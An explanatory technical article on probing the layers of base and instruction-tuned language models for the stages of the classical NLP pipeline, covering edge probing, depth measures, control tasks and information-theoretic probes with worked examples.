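# Layer-wise probing for the stages of the classical NLP pipeline in base and instruction-tuned language models

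## What is the classical NLP pipeline, and what would it mean for a model's layers to follow it?

The classical natural language processing (NLP) pipeline is the sequence of steps software used to analyse text before neural language models largely replaced it. A program first labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, then worked out the grammar of the sentence, the names in it, who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing. Applications such as summarisation used the results.

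A modern language model has no such steps built in. It is a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers with the same design, and its basic training teaches it only to predict text. Researchers can still train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the pipeline's labels from the numbers that each layer produces. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) applied this method to BERT, an early transformer from Google, and reported that the steps appeared at successive depths in roughly the textbook order. Whether that result holds for other models depends partly on which of several meanings of "order" one uses.

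### One sentence through the pipeline

Take an invented news sentence: "Meridian Bank said on Monday that it will close its Leipzig branch."

| Step | What it labels | Result for this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech (POS) tagging | each word | "said" and "close" are verbs, "it" is a pronoun, "branch" is a common noun |
| Constituent parsing | phrases | "its Leipzig branch" is a noun phrase inside the verb phrase "close its Leipzig branch" |
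| Dependency parsing | pairs of words | "it" is the subject of "close", "branch" is its object |
| Named-entity recognition (NER) | names | "Meridian Bank" is an organisation, "Leipzig" a place, "Monday" a date |
| Semantic role labelling (SRL) | each verb and its participants | closing: "it" does it, "its Leipzig branch" undergoes it; saying: Meridian Bank does it, on Monday |
| Coreference | expressions that refer to something | "Meridian Bank", "it" and "its" all refer to the bank |
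| Summarisation | the whole text | "Meridian Bank to close Leipzig branch" |

In the example sentence, a tagger has to use "will" to identify "close" as a verb, because "close" can also be an adjective, as in "a close race". Constituency parsing represents grammar as nested phrases, while dependency parsing represents it as links between words. Semantic roles go beyond grammar. In "The branch closed on Friday", the branch is the subject of the verb, but it is still the thing being closed. Replacing "it" with the bank's name in the summary requires coreference resolution.

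### Which step needed which

*The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the most widely used pipelines. Its developers wrote the first version in 2006 to replace a collection of separate tools and the custom code that tied them together. CoreNLP puts a text into a shared data object, and a series of programs add labels to it in turn. The standard run splits the text into words and sentences, then adds POS tags, the base forms of words, names, a parse and coreference links. Each program declares the labels it requires and supplies.

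Each step was a separate program, either trained on hand-labelled text or written as rules. The steps ran in sequence because each used the labels from earlier steps as part of its input. For example, a coreference program that has the label "organisation" for Meridian Bank can prefer "it" to "she" as a matching pronoun. Errors were also passed on to later steps. If the tagger wrongly labelled "close" as an adjective, the parser had to analyse the sentence using that label.

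Steps in CoreNLP don't always require the output of every earlier step. By default, the parser requires words, sentences and POS tags. The name recogniser requires those and base forms, but not a parse. Neither depends on the other, though the toolkit runs name recognition first. Coreference comes last, and Stanford NLP's *Deterministic Coreference Resolution System*, the documentation for the rule-based version, lists POS tags, base forms, names and a parse as its inputs.

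Some of these requirements belonged to particular programs and had little to do with language itself. According to Stanford NLP's *Constituency Parsing*, certain parsers can do their own POS tagging. They are slightly less accurate overall than the dedicated tagger, but often better where a tag depends on wider syntax, as when a verb form could be finite or non-finite, so parsing can help with the supposedly earlier step of tagging. Stanford NLP's *Coreference Resolution* compares the rule-based system with a statistical one that needs only a dependency parse. On a standard English test set, the statistical system scored 56.2 against 49.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that balances wrong links against missed ones. It took 1.71 seconds per document, while the rule-based system took 3.98, including 3.87 for the earlier steps.

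CoreNLP has no SRL step, but some other toolkits do, such as CLU Lab's *Processors*. Classical role labellers usually worked from a parse, because a verb's participants mostly correspond to phrases. They did not need named-entity labels in the same way. A system can work out that "it" does the closing and label Leipzig as a place in either order, because neither step depends on the other.

Unlike all of these, summarisation was an application that used the pipeline's output. No pipeline step depended on its result, and it had no fixed set of labels to attach to words or phrases. Stanford NLP describes CoreNLP's analyses as building blocks for higher-level applications, and *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) lists summarisation among the "downstream" tasks that people use language models for.

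### What a layer holds

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current models choose the pieces by a compression method that ignores grammar, so "Leipzig" may become two tokens. A look-up table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller BERT model), and every layer produces a new vector for each token. If each word of the example and its full stop is one token, the example has 13 tokens. A 12-layer model then produces 13 vectors for each token, one from the look-up table (counted as layer 0) and one from each of the 12 layers. Probing uses these 169 vectors. To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

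Inside a layer two things happen to a token's vector. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the token's own vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the model adds both results to what was already there:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

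Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention and $f_i^{\ell}$ is that of the feed-forward network. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and notes that information stays in it unless a later layer removes it. So if a probe at layer 9 can tell that "it" is the subject of "close", layer 4 may have computed this and the layers in between may have passed it along unchanged. BERT differs slightly because its older design rescales the vector after each addition. Most newer models rescale only the copy that goes into each block.

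In an encoder such as BERT, every token's vector can take in information from the whole text, but in a decoder such as GPT or Llama, it can take in information only from the token itself and those before it. In the phrase "Meridian Bank", a decoder's vector for "Meridian" therefore contains no information from "Bank" at any layer. A probe on that vector alone must predict whether Meridian is a company, a town or a person without the word that follows.

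A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further, typically on example requests with good answers and then on ratings of its replies. This training changes the weights in the layers but normally not the number or arrangement of the layers, so each layer of the tuned model has a direct counterpart in the base model. Most of the evidence on linguistic structure comes from base encoders. Of the 160 studies that López-Otal and colleagues reviewed, published up to October 2024, 122 used BERT or a single-language variant of it and 13 used GPT-2 or a variant. None used Llama, and the reviewers deliberately excluded chat models.

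### What a probe can establish

To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through a model whose weights stay frozen, collects the vectors at one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them. The researcher then scores the classifier on sentences it was not trained on. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of score against depth. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), for example, trains a separate linear classifier at each layer, and at successive points in the model's training, to predict the hidden symbols of a sentence's parse tree.

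A probe's design includes how much of the sentence the classifier can use. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) gave their classifier only the vectors inside the phrase being labelled, or inside two phrases for tasks that relate one to another. A probe for the type of "Leipzig" then receives only the vectors of "Leipzig", so it can use information from the rest of the sentence only if those vectors already contain it. The researchers also gave the probe the positions of the phrases. For NER, the probe therefore only had to classify names, whereas CoreNLP's recogniser also had to find them.

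A probe's raw score is hard to interpret by itself, because many labels can be predicted from the word alone. "Branch", for example, is nearly always a noun. In a development set that Tenney, Das and Pavlick used, a probe predicted 89% of POS tags correctly at layer 0, before BERT had taken any context into account. A probe that reached 92% at layer 5 would therefore have improved on layer 0 by only three points. For this reason, Tenney, Xia and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on context-free word vectors and compared the results.

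A label is decodable at a layer if a probe of a stated kind predicts it there better than a stated baseline. The result depends on both the probe and the baseline, since a more powerful probe may succeed where a linear one fails, and a probe that beats a weak baseline may only match a stronger one.

### Four claims about order

People use "the layer where the model does parsing" to mean either the layer where parsing first becomes decodable or the layer where it is most decodable. Let $S_\tau(\ell)$ be the score of a probe for task $\tau$ at layer $\ell$, $b_\tau$ the baseline, and $m$ a margin large enough to exclude noise. The task first becomes decodable at the smallest $\ell$ for which $S_\tau(\ell) \geq b_\tau + m$, and it is most decodable at the $\ell$ with the highest $S_\tau(\ell)$.

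They need not agree. Here are invented scores, in per cent, for two probes on a 12-layer model:

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity type | 70 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 94 | 91 |
| Semantic role | 55 | 57 | 66 | 80 | 85 | 83 | 79 |

With layer 0 as the baseline and a margin of five points, entity types first become decodable at layer 2 and semantic roles at layer 4, which is the textbook order. But roles are most decodable at layer 8 and entity types at layer 10, which is the reverse. This can happen because most names are easy to classify from a neighbouring word or two, while a minority, such as "Washington" for a city, a person or a government, need wider context that is available only in higher layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found a similar pattern in a real model, BERT, where many entity labels could be resolved at the first layer, but a probe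 that could weight all the layers put slightly more weight on the high ones. Their two summary statistics, expected layer and centre of gravity, can differ for the same reason.

A third claim is that the representation used for one task may contain the information needed for another. For example, vectors that identify whether "it" refers to Meridian Bank may also contain everything needed to distinguish organisations from people, while vectors that sort names into types may contain no information about pronouns. This task inclusion runs in one direction, and it can hold between two tasks at the same layer. Finding that coreference representations contain entity types would fit the textbook pipeline, but it would not show which the model computes first.

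The fourth claim, that the model uses the information in this order, would make the word "pipeline" literal. In CoreNLP, the coreference program reads the entity labels. The equivalent in a transformer would be later layers computing coreference from entity information that earlier layers wrote. A probe cannot show this because, as the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, probing is correlational, and a label can be present in the vectors without affecting what the model does. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode which of two things causes the other while their yes/no answers fail to express it. Testing whether a model uses the information requires an intervention. In the invented model, a researcher could erase the entity information at layer 4 and probe for roles again at layer 8. If the score stayed at 85, the model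 would have computed roles without the entity types, even though they were available first.

The textbook order is a loose standard for judging a model's layers. The classical programs required only that POS tagging come before everything else, that parsing come before SRL, and that parsing and NER both come before coreference. Of the 120 possible orders of these five tasks, five meet every requirement. One is the order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick expected, which puts parsing before NER. Two others put NER before parsing, as CoreNLP does. A model whose layers resolved coreference before semantic roles would depart from the textbook order without violating any of these requirements.

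## How does a probe assign a depth to a task?

To assign a depth to a task, a researcher scores a probe on each layer or group of layers, then reduces the scores to a single layer number. For the pipeline tasks, the scores mostly come from edge probing, a format that Tenney, Xia and colleagues designed so that one type of classifier could handle every task.

### Edge probing

Edge probing turns each task into labelling one span of text or a pair of spans. The table shows how this works for the sentence "Meridian Bank said on Monday that it will close its Leipzig branch."

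| Task | What the probe receives | Correct label | Possible labels | F1, words only | F1, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | "branch" | common noun | 48 | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| Dependencies | "it" and "close" | subject | 49 | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| NER | "Leipzig" | place | 18 | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| SRL | "close" and "its Leipzig branch" | thing affected | 66 | 75.4 | 91.3 |
| Coreference | "Meridian Bank" and "it" | same | 2 | 74.9 | 90.2 |

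The last two columns give scores that Tenney, Xia and colleagues measured on the 12-layer BERT. The "words only" probe received only the layer 0 vectors, while the "all layers" probe received a weighted mix of the vectors from every layer.

As with NER, the probe receives the correct spans for the other tasks, so it has less to do than the classical programs did. A dependency parser must find the word that "it" depends on, whereas the probe receives both words and only names the relation. For SRL, the probe receives the verb and the participant. For coreference, it judges one pair of expressions at a time. The data set marks only pairs that corefer, so Tenney, Xia and colleagues created negative examples by pairing expressions that the annotators had not linked.

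The procedure is the same for every task:

1. Take the frozen model's vectors for the tokens inside the span or spans.
2. Shorten each vector to 256 numbers with a learned linear map. Tasks with two spans use a separate map for each, since a verb and its participant may call for different information.
3. Pool the vectors in each span into one.
4. If there are two spans, join their vectors end to end. Feed the result to a small neural network that outputs a separate probability for each label.
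5. Train the maps, the pooling and the network together, then score the probe.

The pooling in step 3 is a learned weighted average. If $e_t$ is the shortened vector of token $t$ and $w$ is a vector that the probe learns, then the vector $r$ for span $s$ is

$$r = \sum_{t \in s} a_t e_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(w \cdot e_t)}{\sum_{u \in s} \exp(w \cdot e_u)}$$

The score is F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

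where $TP$ is the number of labels the probe predicted correctly, $FP$ the number it predicted wrongly and $FN$ the number it missed. Tenney, Xia and colleagues added up these counts over all labels before computing the score, so common labels have the most influence on it.

### From scores to a layer number

The simplest rule is to pick the layer where the task is most decodable. Tenney, Das and Pavlick saw two problems with single-layer probes. Information about a span may be spread across several layers, and the model may discard some of it in higher layers. They therefore used two other measures.

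One of them gives the probe a mix of all the layers and examines how much weight it learns to put on each. For token $i$ and task $\tau$, the probe's input is

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers and $\gamma_\tau$ rescales the result. The probe learns one number $a_\tau^{(\ell)}$ per layer, and the softmax function converts these into positive weights that sum to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

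$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

Cumulative scoring instead trains a series of probes. One receives only layer 0, the next receives layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top, with each probe mixing its layers as above. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement in score when the probe can use that layer too:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$$

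The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

The sum starts at layer 1, so it leaves out the examples that the probe gets right from the words alone. It also leaves out those that the probe never gets right. For the rest, the expected layer is roughly the average layer at which the probe starts to label them correctly. This is approximate because F1 is not an average over examples.

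### A four-layer example

Here are invented scores for a model with four layers above the look-up table:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS, this layer only | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| POS, cumulative | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| POS, gain | – | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Coreference, this layer only | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Coreference, cumulative | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
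| Coreference, gain | – | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The best single layer is 2 for POS and 3 for coreference. The expected layers are

$$\text{POS: } \frac{1(0.12) + 2(0.03)}{0.15} = 1.2 \qquad \text{Coreference: } \frac{1(0.05) + 2(0.10) + 3(0.15) + 4(0.05)}{0.35} \approx 2.6$$

Suppose the coreference probe with access to every layer learns the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for layers 0 to 4. Its centre of gravity is 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5, close to its expected layer. But the POS probe could learn the same weights, and the two tasks would then tie at 2.5. Although the POS probe's score stops rising at layer 2, it can still draw mostly on layer 3 as long as that layer also contains the tags. Expected layer depends on where information becomes available, while centre of gravity depends on which layers are most useful to the probe. In BERT, the weights were concentrated well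 above the layers with the largest gains.

Adding a layer can also lower the score, because the probe may overfit to distracting features in that layer. Tenney, Das and Pavlick saw this in the last one or two layers of BERT. Suppose the cumulative POS score fell from 0.95 to 0.93 at layer 4. The gain there would be −0.02, and the expected layer would be (0.12 + 0.06 − 0.08) / 0.13 ≈ 0.8. This is below 1, so it can't be an average of layers 1 to 4. A small drop near the top has a large effect because the formula multiplies it by a high layer number.

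Another option is to average the layer numbers, weighting each by the raw score at that layer. With the single-layer scores above, this gives 2.0 for POS and 2.2 for coreference. Both are near the midpoint of 2 because even the worst layers score well enough to count heavily, so this average can hide real differences between tasks. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, used it to choose a layer for their experiments on two 12-layer models, and the result was nearly always around layer 6.

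### When mixing weights mislead

A mixing weight multiplies a vector, so a layer whose vectors are a tenth as long needs ten times the weight to contribute as much. In XLNet, a relative of BERT, the look-up vectors at layer 0 are far shorter than those of the other layers. Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, found that some coreference probes on XLNet put the most weight on layer 0, which would suggest that coreference needs little context. According to Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, this weight merely compensates for the short vectors. They suggest scaling the vectors to a common length before mixing them. In their own comparison, they probed each layer separately, using a measure based on description length.

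Depth is also hard to assign because each layer's vector includes what earlier layers added. In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) built a BERT-like model in which they could subtract one layer's vector from the next, so that the probe mixed only what each layer had added. For NER, the probe put 18% of its weight on layer 1 and 17% on layer 12, but less than 10% on any layer in between. The centre of gravity of these weights is 6.3, although the probe made little use of layers 6 and 7. A single number can therefore be misleading for a task whose information comes from both ends of the model.

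### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned weights and picks the label with the highest result. A non-linear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds one or more hidden layers, which let it combine features in ways a linear probe cannot, such as assigning a label only when exactly one of two features is present. The standard edge-probing classifier is an MLP, but *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021) keeps the span format and uses a linear classifier.

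The choice between a linear probe and an MLP can change the depth assigned to a task. If a label is present at layer 3 but only becomes linearly readable at layer 6, an MLP will detect it earlier than a linear probe. But when an MLP scores higher than a linear probe, the layer may encode the label non-linearly, or the MLP may have learned more of the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the input.

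### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by also training it on a control task. For POS tagging, this task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. "Branch" might always be tagged as a preposition, and "Leipzig" as a past-tense verb. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag.

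They also made a control for finding the word that each word depends on. It gives every vocabulary item one of three random rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. In both cases,

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first of the two contextual layers in ELMo, a 2018 model that is not a transformer. The results are percentages. A bilinear probe is the version of a linear probe used for pairs of words.

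| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| POS, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| POS, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On POS, the large MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points but was much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and is the usual way to restrain it, did not help. On dependency links, an MLP with two hidden layers still beat the bilinear probe, 92.8 to 91.0, after the researchers had tuned both for selectivity. The simpler probe may therefore be unable to extract some of the syntactic information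 in ELMo.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear POS probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, so the best-layer rule would place POS in the first. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe can use a word's identity as a shortcut to its tag.

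In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied the same idea to every layer of 25 models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They trained linear probes and MLPs to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its base form. The linear probes were more selective on average for both tasks, which suggests that the MLPs used much of their extra capacity to memorise. For base forms, selectivity was close to zero at all depths. "Walked" nearly always has the base form "walk", just as it always has the same control label, so a probe that recognises the word can solve both the base-form task and the control task. The low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the layers lack information about base forms.

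*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a similar objection. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has only one tag. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, unlike for the linguistic task it is supposed to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe, and not the model's vectors, can help with random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a POS control, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by that measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A layer that makes words easy to recognise also makes it easier to attach random labels to them, so low selectivity may reflect the layer as well as the probe.

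Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could exploit a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, so the study used two controls. One gave every vector at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels within each position. A similar control for coreference would have to address shortcuts such as repeated names or the distance between expressions, which random labels for single words do not test for.

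### Other choices that affect the result

When a tokeniser splits a word, a researcher has to choose which token's vector to probe. Ács and colleagues trained probes to predict the grammatical case of Finnish nouns, which usually shows in the word's ending. At layer 6 of multilingual BERT, accuracy was 33.0% with the first token and 90.7% with the last. The gap was larger in lower layers, probably because attention had moved less information from the ending to the first token. Using first tokens would therefore place the task at too deep a layer. The choice made little difference in English, where multilingual BERT splits only 14% of words. POS accuracy was 95.5% with the first token and 95.7% with the last, and the NER scores were 91.0 and 90.7. In a decoder, only the last of a word's tokens can attend to the whole word, which is a reason to use it, as Li and Subramani did.

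The pooling method also matters for longer spans. Toshniwal and colleagues compared six methods on frozen models. Methods that use only the first and last tokens did best at labelling phrases, where a plain average trailed the best method by more than ten F1 points. For coreference, it was better to use the whole span. The choice made little difference for NER because most names are short. The probes' learned layer weights stayed fairly stable across methods, so pooling seems to affect scores more than depths.

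Uneven label frequencies can also distort a comparison. In the edge-probing data, about two thirds of the SRL training examples are core roles, such as who does something and who or what it affects. Less common roles, such as purpose and cause, have much less influence on the overall score, and therefore on the depth. In coreference, a probe that always predicts "different" is right as often as that label occurs. Samuel and colleagues' probe scored 85.6 on coreference even when the model had random weights, compared with 69.9 on POS. Training the model added about 10 points on coreference and 28 on POS.

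The expected layer also depends on the score at layer 0. If the POS probe in the four-layer example had scored 0.90 on words alone instead of 0.80, its expected layer would have risen from 1.2 to 1.6 without any change in the scores at higher layers. When the layer 0 score is high, the expected layer also describes fewer examples. On the 12-layer BERT, context added 15.9 F1 points for SRL but only 5.3 for NER, so the expected layer for NER reflects only about one label in twenty.

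## What do information-based probes measure that accuracy does not?

Accuracy measures how often a probe's top guess is right. Information-based probes measure, in bits, how much the vectors help a probe predict a label, and some also account for how many examples the probe needs or how complex it must be. Researchers developed them partly in response to the finding that probes often do much better on a transformer's higher layers. This was puzzling because a transformer computes each layer from the one below and receives no new text on the way, so in one standard sense a higher layer cannot contain more information about a sentence than a lower one.

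### The data-processing argument

The entropy $H(T)$ of a label $T$ is the average number of bits it takes to specify the label. Choosing among 16 equally likely POS tags takes 4 bits. The mutual information between the label and some vectors $R$, also known as Shannon information, is the entropy that seeing the vectors removes:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

If the vectors narrow the 16 tags down to two equally likely ones, one bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 3 bits. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on the vectors can increase this number. For a transformer, this means

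$$I(T;X^{(\ell+1)}) \le I(T;X^{(\ell)})$$

where $X^{(\ell)}$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens at layer $\ell$.

The total information about a text almost certainly stays the same from layer to layer in decoders too. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder with random starting weights and ordinary training gives different texts different vectors, with probability one. The paper's algorithm for recovering a text from the vectors at one layer made no errors on 100 texts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2.

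A single token's vector can still gain information through attention. In the Meridian Bank sentence, the vector for "close" can gain information from "will", which marks "close" as a verb. The sequence as a whole gains no information, since "will" was in it from the start.

In a decoder, this kind of gain may end very early. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last token's vector across 100,000 texts and found no two alike at any layer, including the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Every token in a decoder is the last token of the text up to that point, so after one layer its vector already identifies that whole text in principle, and higher layers cannot add Shannon information. If a probe can first predict a label at layer 9 of such a model, the layers in between have changed the form of the information, which is usually what it means for information to "emerge" at a layer.

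In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues used the inequality in 2020 to question the purpose of probing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Probing is an attempt to estimate $I(T;R)$, the mutual information between a label and a representation.
2. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. This can never be lower than the true $H(T \mid R)$, so a probe can only underestimate the information. The best estimate comes from the best probe, however complex.
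3. BERT almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different vector, so one could in principle recover the sentence $S$ from its vectors. Applying the inequality in both directions gives

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

BERT's vectors and the raw sentence contain the same information about any label. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much a sentence determines its POS tags, which is a fact about the language rather than about BERT. It would also give every layer the same score.

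Real probes are not perfect, as the experiments in the same paper show. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in 11 languages. In English, POS tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which the fastText probe left 0.39 bits unexplained and the BERT probe 0.23. In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits unexplained and the BERT probe 0.36. BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because they identify the word. The probe failed to extract that information because its training set was limited. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of "ease of extraction", which they left to others.

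They also proposed an alternative to Hewitt and Liang's random labels: keeping the real labels and replacing each contextual vector with a context-free one. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports that controlling the labels and controlling the vectors are equivalent as long as the control is random. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Conditional probing* (2021). They accepted the mathematics but denied that probing should estimate mutual information at all. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. The readable version is still more useful, and in their view BERT similarly makes the information in a sentence easier to use.

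### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already supplied a definition that fits this reply. They measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](t)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

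$f[r](t)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct label $t$ given the vector $r$, and the infimum selects the best predictor in the family. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the uncertainty left by the best predictor that ignores the vector. If the family includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

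Subject–verb agreement in English is a small example. "The branch closes" and "The branches close" are correct, while "The branch close" and "The branches closes" are not. Suppose a layer's vector contains two numbers: $p$ is 1 if the subject is plural, and $v$ is 1 if the verb ends in "-s". The next layer adds a third number, $c = |p - v|$.

| Sentence | $p$ | $v$ | $c$ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
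| The branch closes | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| The branches close | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| The branch close | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| The branches closes | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

If the four sentences are equally common, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and $p$ and $v$ together determine it completely, so the Shannon information is 1 bit at both layers. But the best a linear probe on $p$ and $v$ can do is give each answer a probability of one half, because neither number predicts the label by itself and no weighted sum separates the correct sentences from the incorrect ones. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero until the model has computed $c$, when it rises to 1 bit. An MLP probe can compute $c$ from $p$ and $v$, so for a family of MLPs the information is available one layer earlier.

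To estimate usable information, a researcher trains an ordinary probe and reports its cross-entropy on held-out examples. Cross-entropy can change even when accuracy does not. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.6 at one layer and 0.99 at the next, its accuracy is the same, but its cross-entropy falls from 0.74 bits to 0.01. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, Hewitt and colleagues measured a POS accuracy of 97.5% at layer 2 and 96.9% at layer 12. Cross-entropy rose by about a third, from 0.119 bits to 0.161.

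### Description length

Two layers can have the same usable information even if a probe needs ten times as many examples to extract it from one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, designed a measure that includes this effort. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe lets her compress the labels, because a label to which the probe assigns probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. But Bob doesn't have her probe, so the message must also contain enough information for him to reconstruct it.

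The variational code charges for the probe directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[C(w)\right], \qquad C(w) = \sum_{j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

Alice and Bob agree in advance on $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the probe's weights $w$. Training produces a new distribution $\beta$, and the first term is the number of bits needed to describe the change. Weights that need little precision add few bits. The second term is the average of $C(w)$, the number of bits needed to send the labels $y_j$, given the vectors $x_j$, using a probe with weights $w$. Because training minimises the sum of the two terms, it also removes units the probe does not need.

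With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first block of labels without compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses hers to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and $M$ blocks, the first of which contains $n_1$ labels, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{M} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } k} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{k-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

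where $p_{k-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $k-1$ blocks. Here is an invented case with 800 labels and 16 possible tags:

| Labels sent | Examples used for training | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total bits | | 700 | 1,050 |

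The probes end up equally good, at 0.25 bits per label, but layer B's code is 50% longer because its probe learned more slowly.

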